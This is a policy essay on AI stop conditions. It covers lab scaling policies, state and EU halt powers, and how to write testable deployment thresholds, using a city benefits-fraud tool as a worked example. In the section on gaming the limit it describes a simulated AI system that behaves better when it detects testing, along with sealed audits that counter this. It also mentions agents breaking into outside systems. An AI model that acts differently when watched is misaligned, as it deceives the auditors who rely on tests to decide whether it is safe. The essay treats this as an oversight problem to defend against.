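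If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because competitors' models are just as risky, it has to publish its comparison with those models. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. These requirements make it harder to use competitors as an excuse, though Anthropic still makes the comparison itself.

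### Why the company changed its mind

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research, which could make the world "less safe". Anthropic adds in its 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

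Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had shown little interest in safety rules. Some future safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

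Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any stop condition has this weakness if the company itself judges whether it has been met.

Anthropic does credit the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters that block help with weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. This supports the argument for committing to conditions before the decision. But the commitment held where Anthropic could meet the conditions at a reasonable cost, and the company dropped it before reaching the levels where complying might have been ruinous.

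### What critics said

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's honesty about promises it did not intend to keep, but argued that people had relied on them. Breaking them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other in future, including in any agreement to slow down together. This would be a serious problem for Anthropic's own argument, which depends on such an agreement.

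Williams and Freund also worried that governments would lose a warning. If Anthropic had paused, governments might have concluded that the danger was real and acted on it. They thought a report that described the risk as unacceptable and then defended deployment would be easier to ignore. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitment but not the new risk reports that came with it.

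In the end they were more positive than negative. They thought a company was unlikely to keep a promise that would leave it unable to compete, and that openly abandoning a commitment was better than keeping one that a footnote could cancel. This is a good defence of removing the old wording, but not of replacing it with so little. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve any deployment above a certain level of capability, neither of which would depend on what competitors did.

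Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the first stage of training would begin in January instead of November, and that the company would extend the delay if safety work was not far enough along. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not obviously object to the delay, though share prices move for many reasons.

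So Anthropic could slow down without a rule requiring it. The public cannot know whether it would if a rival were about to overtake it, which is when the old promise would have mattered most.

### Exceptions in other companies' policies

OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its safeguards depend on competitors. Under the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really shifted, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, one company's security measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them. DeepSeek's policy needs no exception for rivals' releases, because they automatically change the level against which DeepSeek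 rates its own models.

OpenAI's exception applies once a competitor has released something, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's 2024 version could apply when a competitor was only "on track" to pass a threshold. If two companies had exceptions like Anthropic's 2024 one, each could relax its safeguards because it expected the other to, and so make the other's expectation come true.

### Two developers

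A numerical example makes Anthropic's argument easier to assess. Suppose only two developers, A and B, can build a powerful model, and each can release it now or wait until its safeguards are ready. Each release now adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each later release adds 1. The total is 8 points if both release now and 2 if both wait.

If A waits alone, the total should fall to 5, since A adds 1 and B adds 4. But A's waiting may also increase the risk from B by some amount *x*. B might win A's customers and spend the money on a larger model, or it might have less safety research to learn from.

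| Total risk, in percentage points | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 8 | 5 + *x* |
| A waits | 5 + *x* | 2 |

If A waits alone, the total risk falls when *x* is less than 3, the amount of risk A removes from its own release. With *x* at 1, the total falls from 8 to 6. With *x* at 4, it rises to 9, and in that case Anthropic's argument is correct.

Nobody has measured *x*, and it could be negative. B might respond to A's pause by improving its own safeguards, or a government might take the pause as a warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. Recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice explained this to the companies they had turned down, and those companies became more interested in the practice. A pause could spread in the same way.

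The size of A's lead also matters. If A is far ahead, it can wait a while without letting B overtake it, so *x* should be small. If A is behind, waiting may achieve little. For example, if B has already released an equally dangerous model, A's release might add only 2 points instead of 4. Waiting would then save 1 point, and an *x* of 1 would cancel that benefit. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep its commitment to delay when it is clearly in front, but it also gives every company not clearly in front a reason to estimate *x* on the high side.

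The companies also care about money. Suppose each earns $5 billion if both release now and $4 billion if both wait. If only one releases now, it earns $9 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Each company counts every point of total risk as a $0.5 billion cost. When *x* is 1, A's results in billions of dollars are as follows.

| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 5 − 4 = 1 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
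| A waits | 1 − 3 = −2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

A and B are each $3 billion better off releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release, and each ends up with $1 billion. If both had waited, each would have had $3 billion, and the risk would have been 2 points instead of 8. Even a developer that cares about the risk will find it hard to keep a promise to wait in this situation, although it would gladly accept a rule that bound both.

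Such a rule has to remove the $3 billion advantage. A fine could do this if it was certain and larger than $3 billion, or if it was larger than $6 billion and regulators caught only half of the violations. Giving regulators the power to stop the release would also work, and they would not have to calculate a fine.

A third developer outside the rule brings the problem back in a milder form. Making both A and B wait removes 6 points of risk, so the rule still lowers total risk if the outsider's risk rises by less than 6. A pause by A alone lowers total risk only if the risk from other developers rises by less than 3. The example leaves out the benefits that hospitals and other users lose while both companies wait, and a full comparison would include them.

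### New York's deleted ban

New York's legislature passed a stop rule in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most advanced models. They could not deploy such a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A chatbot whose bad medical advice seriously injured 100 people would probably have fallen outside the definition.

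These numbers defined the harm but not how much risk of it was unreasonable. For example, the bill did not settle whether a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 100 people posed an unreasonable risk. A court would have had to decide, probably by looking at what a careful developer would have done.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted to write AI companies' voluntary promises into law. Technology companies and investors objected that the standard was vague, that developers could become liable for other people's misuse, and that states would end up with different rules. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the law to match California's SB 53, a 2025 law that relies on published safety frameworks and contains no general ban on risky releases. President Trump added federal pressure by ordering the Justice Department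 to challenge state AI laws. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendment removed its ban on risky releases.

The remaining duties concern transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

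The original fines alone would not have deterred much, since $30 million is 1 per cent of the advantage from early release in the example above. But the attorney general could also have asked a court to block a release. Under the amended law, a developer that publishes a permissive framework, follows it and reports incidents honestly complies, however dangerous its model is.

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework could still give the company's stop conditions some legal force, if the company puts them in the document the law covers. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

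### California's halt orders

Political pressure can also revive a stop rule. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting report, published in November, recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The power is meant for cases where the developer cannot or will not contain the danger itself (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

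Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For example, if a model was dangerous only because it could reach the internet, they might have to cut that connection rather than shut down the whole service. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order when the danger passed, and the state's emergency office would investigate afterwards.

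Acting before going to court makes sense when a model is breaking into other systems every hour. But a mistaken order could interrupt a service that hospitals use before any judge has looked at the evidence. The strict trigger and the duty to choose the mildest measure reduce that danger. They also make the power unsuitable for a model that is merely too risky to launch, because the threat from such a model is rarely imminent.

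Under other recommendations, which would apply earlier, the state would set baseline safety standards and licensed auditors would test models during training and before release. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a requirement that large developers show they can shut their models down, and a suggestion that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. METR employee Rif Saurous had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a further power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

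California could bind both developers in the example, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. But the report has no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom first asked lawmakers to pass the bills within 30 days, before he left office. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. A law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but calling one will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

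### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

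The power to restrict a model matters more than the fine in the two-developer example. A company with a turnover of $60 billion would risk a fine of at most $1.8 billion, less than the $3 billion it gains by releasing early. Losing access to the European market could cost much more, and the rule applies to every provider that sells there, wherever it is based.

The Commission's power is also limited. It covers models on the EU market, so a developer could withhold a model from the EU and release it elsewhere. It also leaves out testing before a model reaches the market, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. And a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, because the Commission must first find grounds to act.

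### Shared limits among the companies

The developers have also discussed binding one another. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Anthropic also wanted a credible way to verify that each lab had slowed down, and cited arms-control treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must decide the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

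On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, under which the laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This conditional stop would apply to all participants. The same day, Amodei called for legislation "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. That is close to the promise Anthropic had withdrawn in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

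Companies that share a limit need to measure it the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing among eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that an auditor could calculate for different companies' models on the same text.

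Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without improving how well it predicts ordinary text. If A and B agreed to limit only perplexity, both could keep the agreement and still race. OpenAI's August pause had concerned reinforcement learning.

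Neither proposal is binding yet, and an agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead, so American companies could delay a few times by themselves and stay ahead, but they would lose the lead in an open-ended stop.

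## How is a stop condition written so that it can be applied?

Someone has to apply the words of a stop condition to a particular system. New York's original bill would have left a court to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant. Buyers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says there is no widely agreed way to measure whether an AI system is "good enough" to go live. An organisation therefore has to write its own definition.

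A simple rule needs only a trigger, an action and a person to decide. If the city expects its supplier or its own benefits office to dispute the result, it needs to settle more in advance.

| Part | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The office should not use the software if it is unfair | The office shall keep the software off unless tests show a wrongful-flag rate below 1 per cent in every listed group |
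| Measure | Errors are kept low | Honest claimants flagged, divided by all honest claimants tested, separately for each group |
| Evidence | The supplier provides test results | A random sample of the city's own recent claims, with a 95 per cent upper bound below the limit |
| Decision | Management reviews the results | The city auditor, who does not report to the benefits office, decides |
| Missing evidence | Gaps are noted | A group with too little evidence has not passed |
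| Waiver | Exceptions may be made where justified | The city council may grant one waiver of up to 90 days and must publish its reasons |
| End of the stop | Use resumes once the problem is fixed | Use resumes when the corrected version passes a new test on fresh claims and the auditor signs |

The weak wordings show staff what matters, which may be enough for a tool that sorts the office's post, but they fail when somebody has a reason to argue.

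The measure is the easiest part to get wrong. "One per cent wrongful flags" could mean 1 per cent of honest claimants or 1 per cent of flags. In the district with 9,800 honest claims and 200 fraudulent ones, software that caught 120 frauds and flagged 1 per cent of the honest claimants would wrongly flag 98 people. It would be exactly at the limit by the city's measure, but 45 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

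### Two wrongful flags in 400

Suppose the city tests the software on 400 honest claims from one group, and it wrongly flags two. That is 0.5 per cent, half the limit. The software still stays off, because with only 400 tests the low rate could be luck, and the rate on future claims could be above the limit.

If the software's true rate were exactly 1 per cent, it should not pass. It would produce four wrongful flags in 400 on average, but it would have about a 24 per cent chance of producing two or fewer, and so of matching or beating this result.

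To find the upper bound, the city raises the assumed true error rate until a result this good would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. That happens at about 1.6 per cent, so the city has not shown that the rate is below 1 per cent. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives the bound after *k* errors in *n* tests as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

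If the tests find no errors, the city can use the same arithmetic as for a limit of one in 200. At a limit of 1 per cent, the chance of a clean run (0.99 to the power of the number of claims) first drops below 5 per cent at 299 claims. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning test results into deployment decisions, gives the same figure, along with 29 clean tests for a 10 per cent limit and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the limit they support.

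| Wrongful flags in the test | Honest claims needed to show a rate below 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Two wrongful flags would therefore have been acceptable in a larger test. But the city has to choose the test's size beforehand, because extending it after every disappointing result would give bad software extra chances to pass.

The rule would also usually fail decent software. Software with a true wrongful-flag rate of 0.5 per cent would, as calculated earlier, have only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 honest claims without a wrongful flag. A test of about 1,950 honest claims that allowed up to 12 wrongful flags would give it roughly an 80 per cent chance of passing. But investigators first have to establish that each test claim is honest, and at three hours a claim, even 299 claims would take them about 900 hours.

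### Small groups

Testing all claimants together would take far fewer cases, but an overall figure can hide a badly treated minority. In one of deVadoss's simulations, the limit is a 5 per cent failure rate. The system fails 2 per cent of the time for most people and 15 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. An overall test of 400 cases approves this system about 85 per cent of the time. A larger overall test is even more likely to approve it, because it measures the acceptable average more precisely. Random sampling would need about 31,200 cases in total to include enough from the small group.

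A limit that applies to every group prevents this, but some groups are too small for even perfect software to meet it. If the city's records include only 120 honest claimants of a certain nationality, and the software flags none of them, the upper bound on its rate of wrongful flags is still about 2.5 per cent, which is over the limit.

The problem gets worse with more groups. Suppose the city lists eight groups and tests 299 honest claims from each, allowing no errors. Software with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would pass in any one group about 74 per cent of the time, but in all eight only about 9 per cent of the time. Testing 628 claims per group and allowing up to two errors in each would raise its chance of passing all eight to about 81 per cent, but the city would then need more than 5,000 honest claims in total.

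Some existing schemes leave small groups out of their judgments. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for clinical software, reports results for groups of fewer than 30 patients but does not count them towards the verdict. Peter Schofield, the top official at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), told a parliamentary committee that the department would assess its fraud analytics for the characteristics on which it had "robust data". This avoids drawing conclusions from noise, but it gives the least protection to the people about whom there is least data.

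The effect of a stop condition also depends on what the city requires the test to prove. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that a group of a few people may never yield conclusive evidence of bias, however large the observed gap. A rule that stops the software only when somebody proves bias may therefore never protect such a group, while a rule that requires proof of a low error rate may never allow the software to be used.

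*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A small group can therefore score zero, the best result, although nobody has shown that the software treats its members fairly. The city should treat such a group as unresolved. To gather more evidence, it could run the software silently beside its caseworkers for another year. It could combine two nationalities, at the risk of hiding a problem that affects only one. It could also send every flag in a small group to an independent caseworker before anyone contacts the claimant, which would reduce the harm while the city collects more data but would not show that the software is accurate. The rule should specify which of these options the auditor may accept, since otherwise the supplier will propose the easiest.

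### When the evidence is missing or unclear

Two errors in 400 don't show that the software breaks the limit either. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this kind of result inconclusive. Under their rule, a system passes a test if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise, the tester needs more data.

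Designers disagree about what should happen after an inconclusive result. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, sends these results to manual review because teams may want to accept them with human oversight. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for systems that answer questions from stored documents, also allows manual review but never approves a release automatically when evidence is missing. It blocks a release for certain critical failures, such as leaking personal data, even if someone has mistakenly set that test to report failures without blocking.

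Manual review can be a stop or a loophole, depending on whether the system runs in the meantime and who does the reviewing. Srivastava sets a stricter rule where the possible harm is severe or irreversible. Full deployment must wait while a claim about that harm remains unresolved, and limited use needs a tested control that prevents the harm from reaching people. Running the system on a small share of cases is not enough, because if the city tried the software on 5 per cent of claims, it would wrongly accuse fewer families, but each of those families could still lose its rent money.

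Srivastava also requires the person who approves such a system to be separate from both the evaluators and the business owner. In the city, the auditor would decide using tests that neither the supplier nor the benefits office had run alone. This takes time, and a small city may have to share an auditor with its neighbours.

### A minimum for each score, or an average

Most systems have to meet several conditions at once. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which Saparning proposed in January 2026, rates a system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions and normally requires a minimum score on each. Suppose every minimum is 70 and the city's software gets the following scores.

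| Dimension | What it covers | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 90 | Pass |
| Alignment | Fit with human goals, professional norms and rules | 85 | Pass |
| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination | 88 | Pass |
| Control | Reliability of human override and shutdown | 40 | Fail |
| Auditability | Completeness of logs and records | 92 | Pass |

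The average is 79, so the software would pass if the city averaged the scores, but it fails the minimum for control. The minimum is the better rule here, because excellent records document the damage but don't help staff switch off software that is stopping people's payments. An average makes sense when a strength compensates for a weakness, as when a slower tool is also cheaper. Saparning allows weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses.

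Each dimension with a minimum makes approval harder. If an acceptable system had a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of five minimums, and the results were independent, it would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of the margin of error is the score that counts, so a 74 with a margin of 6 points would count as 68 and fail.

Saparning's risk scale, if read literally, favours more dangerous systems. The externality scale has the same fault because Saparning defines externality as the size of the effects on third parties. But Saparning also describes a system losing its authorisation when its risk score falls too low, so a higher score is probably meant to indicate a safer system.

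Saparning leaves the thresholds to regulators, who would set them for each jurisdiction and field of use. A hospital tool could need different scores in the EU and the United States, based on the same evidence. A system that passed would get a digital certificate with an expiry date, and the authority could attach conditions to its approval or revoke the certificate later. But Saparning proposes no threshold values for hospitals, benefits or any other field, and it is not clear how testers would turn the reliability of a shutdown mechanism into a score of 40. Regulators would have to settle both before they could use the score to stop a deployment. Saparning also expects whoever runs the scheme to profit once certificates become indispensable, which is a reason not to let the people who sell certificates influence the thresholds.

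Schemes for medicine and defence use similar gates. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model on 2,000 synthetic patients. It ranked them by risk extremely well, with an AUC of 0.96, but it failed, partly because modest random changes to its inputs altered about one decision in ten, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. Their test of whether predictions match patients' medical needs never blocks deployment, because its result depends on how the tester measures need. In one case the same model looked acceptable by one measure and not by another. Leaving such a test out of the verdict is honest, but a hospital could then deploy a system that serves the neediest patients badly.

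In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose five gates for American military AI: alignment with commanders' intent, tested reliability, governance, data and the readiness of the people who will use it. The last gate is useful because software can pass every technical test and still fail if its operators trust it blindly or ignore it. Browne and Bailey admit that some judgements are subjective and that staff can treat governance as a box-ticking exercise. They mostly leave the military to set the pass marks, so their scheme is more useful for choosing which questions to ask than for deciding whether a system passes.

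### Conditions without a number

Some conditions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether claimants can appeal, whether the city has a legal right to the data, and whether someone on duty can switch the software off. These conditions don't require an error rate and are often the easiest to apply, provided the wording can be checked. The office could claim to meet the condition "Appropriate appeal procedures are in place" by pointing to a web form. The rule suggested by the Dutch childcare case, that the office may not act on a flag until a named official has answered the claimant's objections, is easier to check. The auditor could test it before launch by submitting ten trial appeals and checking how they are handled.

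Srivastava counts human review as a safeguard only if somebody has measured whether reviewers catch planted errors at a realistic workload. To measure this, the city could add 50 flags it knows to be wrong to the caseworkers' normal queue. If they confirmed 30 of them, the review would offer little protection, even though a person had examined every case. The reviewer must also be able to block or reverse the action, or the claim that a human controls it is false.

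The DWP tries to keep its caseworkers from deferring to a model used to detect fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive high-risk cases mixed with a control group, and they are not given risk ratings or told that a model selected the case. The control group also lets the department compare what investigators find in the two groups.

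### Triggers after launch

A stop condition should list drift, incidents and changes of use as reasons to stop. Drift means that software that passed its test can get worse without anyone changing it. For example, new benefit rules or a sudden rise in rents might make honest claims look unusual. An incident could be an eviction after a false accusation, and a change of use could be passing the fraud flags to the housing department. A limit on the average error rate is not enough, because it will not detect a single disaster or a new use of the flags.

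Monitoring catches a large rise in failures faster than a small one. In deVadoss's simulation, when a system's failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 per cent, the monitor raised the alarm in every run, after about 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8 per cent, the monitor raised the alarm within 1,000 cases in 45 per cent of runs. The city therefore needs scheduled retests as well as an alarm.

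A stop condition's action matters as much as its trigger. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) retrains its model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment identifies statistical disparities, according to its published description. In February 2024 an internal analysis found statistically significant disparities in the vetting of Universal Credit payments for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). Under a rule like the department's, such a finding leads to retraining, but nobody has to suspend the old model in the meantime.

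Statistical significance is also a poor trigger by itself, because it depends on the number of claimants as well as the size of the gap. Flag rates of 1.0 and 1.1 per cent differ significantly with a million claimants in each of two groups, while rates of 1 and 5 per cent do not with 100 in each. The city should state how large a gap is unacceptable, then require enough data to detect it.

Proposals differ on how much to retest after an update. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025), which is about medical AI, recommends rechecking all the agreed measures after any modification, because a small technical change can affect fairness. Srivastava would retest in proportion to the change. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, so a major change to the model invalidates a test that relied on the model but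 not a check of the appeals process. This requires less testing, but a hundred small updates could add up to a new system without triggering a full test. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests a limit on cumulative change.

deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only the system's failures will always see an improvement after a shutdown, even if the manual replacement is so expensive or slow that people are worse off. The city should therefore also record how long claimants wait while the software is off.

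### Gaming the limit

A supplier who can choose the test cases will be tempted to choose easy ones. deVadoss simulated 500 cases in which the deployer declared which situations its system would face. When there was no penalty for a false declaration, telling the truth was the deployer's best strategy in only 2.4 per cent of the simulated cases. The auditor should therefore draw the test cases from the city's own claims.

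Some AI systems may also behave better when they recognise a test. deVadoss simulated a system that failed 6 per cent of the time, above the limit of 5 per cent, but failed less often when it detected testing. The system passed 74 per cent of the time if it always detected testing, but only 0.2 per cent of the time with a sealed audit. In a sealed audit, the auditor secretly selects random live cases in advance, publishes a coded record of the selection that nobody can alter, and checks the outcomes afterwards. The city could do this before launch by running the software on live claims while caseworkers ignore its output.

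Another tactic is to keep retaking the test. If software with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The city could instead allow a 2.5 per cent chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halve it on each later one, so that the total chance of a false pass would never exceed 5 per cent. The first attempt would need 368 honest claims without an error, and each retry about 69 more. In the long run, this also makes it very hard for good software to return to use. deVadoss's simulations show the same trade-off.

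The settings used to run a model can change whether it passes a test. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a language model in a compressed format that is common in commercial use. On an employment classification task, it selected 54 per cent of people, compared with 45 per cent in the reference format. It also passed a fairness test that the reference version had failed, because the gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points and the limit was 5. When the two versions selected the same number of people, the compressed one failed too. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) found that small changes in a decision threshold could also change whether a system was judged ready. The city should test the exact version and settings it will use, and treat a result very close to the limit as unresolved.

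A limit can also stop tracking the harm it was meant to prevent. The benefits office could lower its wrongful-flag rate by renaming some flags "queries" while still delaying the payments, which would leave families no better off. The city can guard against this by also measuring the harm more directly, such as by counting how many honest households waited more than a week for their money. Changing the test cases regularly also helps, provided the level of acceptable harm stays the same.

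### Waivers and restarts

Waivers exist because written rules cannot foresee everything. Browne and Bailey would let the military field a system that only partly meets one criterion if the need is urgent, as long as commanders know the shortfall and plan for it. But they would not allow deployment if the system scored low on alignment or reliability. A rule should therefore list the conditions that nobody can waive. The city might allow a short delay to a scheduled retest but never permit the office to stop payments without an appeal.

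In Srivastava's scheme, every exception needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and it does not change the test result. An unproven claim is still recorded as unproven, so the next official cannot mistake the exception for a passed test.

Officials can keep renewing a waiver even if it has an expiry date, as NASA's manager did for six shuttle flights in a row. The city could let the council renew a waiver once, then require it to either amend the rule in public or switch the software off. The city should also require the same signature for relabelling a use or calling it a pilot, since American agencies found this easier than asking for a waiver.

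A stop should end with new evidence rather than a promise that the fault has gone. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own test. If the supplier retrains the software to reduce wrongful flags among pensioners, it may start flagging more students, so the auditor has to test all the groups again. The auditor has to use fresh benefit claims, because the supplier may have used the old ones in the retraining. Before the restart, the office should also restore any payments it stopped because of the fault.

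The rule should limit how long the city waits for a corrected version. If none passes within a year, the city could end the contract and return permanently to manual checks, instead of paying for software it cannot use.

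## Should standards only enable deployment, never forbid it?

Most of the rules discussed so far would give the city reasons to keep its fraud software switched off. But many economists, lawyers and officials think a standard should mainly help organisations use AI. They would leave prohibitions to legislators, or do without them.

### The turn towards growth

Governments have moved towards this view since early 2025. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) traces the change in four jurisdictions. In the United States, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's order on AI with one aimed at removing barriers to innovation. In Britain, the government dismissed the head of its competition authority in January 2025 for paying too little attention to growth. That October it proposed "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.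 In the EU, a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, partly blamed Europe's lag in productivity on rules that apply before a product is sold, and the AI Act was one of his main examples.

Australia changed direction most sharply. In September 2024 its government proposed "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI and asked the public whether it should ban some uses. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, opposed the plan. In December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails in its new National AI Plan. The plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, relies on existing laws to deal with AI risks, but says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

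The turn towards growth did not remove every prohibition. Vought's memorandum told American agencies to adopt AI faster and to stop uses that lacked safeguards. The EU amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also banned nudification tools.

### Helping companies build on each other's work

Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from how companies build AI. One company may collect data, a second train a general model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the finished system to the city. Standards set out who handles which task, what form the data take and how the companies check each other's work. Without standards, one company would have to build everything, or the companies would have to trust each other's work without checking it.

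The city's supplier would benefit from such a standard. Yoo wants developers to disclose the range of their training data, because models are more reliable inside that range than outside it. If the supplier learned that a model was trained on few claims from pensioners, it could test the model on pensioners' claims before selling it. Yoo also wants developers to disclose how much of the data was synthetic, meaning generated by software. Synthetic data can improve a model at first, but it adds no new examples of rare events, and too much of it makes the model worse.

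Yoo also expects this approach to make AI safer, since no company in the chain wants to deploy a system that performs poorly, and the company that provides the final product bears most of the liability. Because adoption is voluntary, users can pick the standards that work and abandon the rest.

However, Yoo's own list of what an AI standard should contain includes performance requirements that systems "must meet" and a statement of acceptable levels of risk. A system that misses the requirements fails the standard, and an acceptable level of risk implies that higher levels are unacceptable. Yoo could answer that the statement only informs buyers, since the provider states the risk it considers acceptable and each buyer decides whether to take it. That is fair to the city and its supplier, because either can refuse the deal, but a claimant who loses a payment has no part in the sale and may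 never see the disclosure. Self-interest also doesn't reliably keep poor systems out of use, as the case of Epic's sepsis tool showed. Yoo admits that voluntary standards are vulnerable to industry capture and races to the bottom, but thinks government rules have the same weaknesses.

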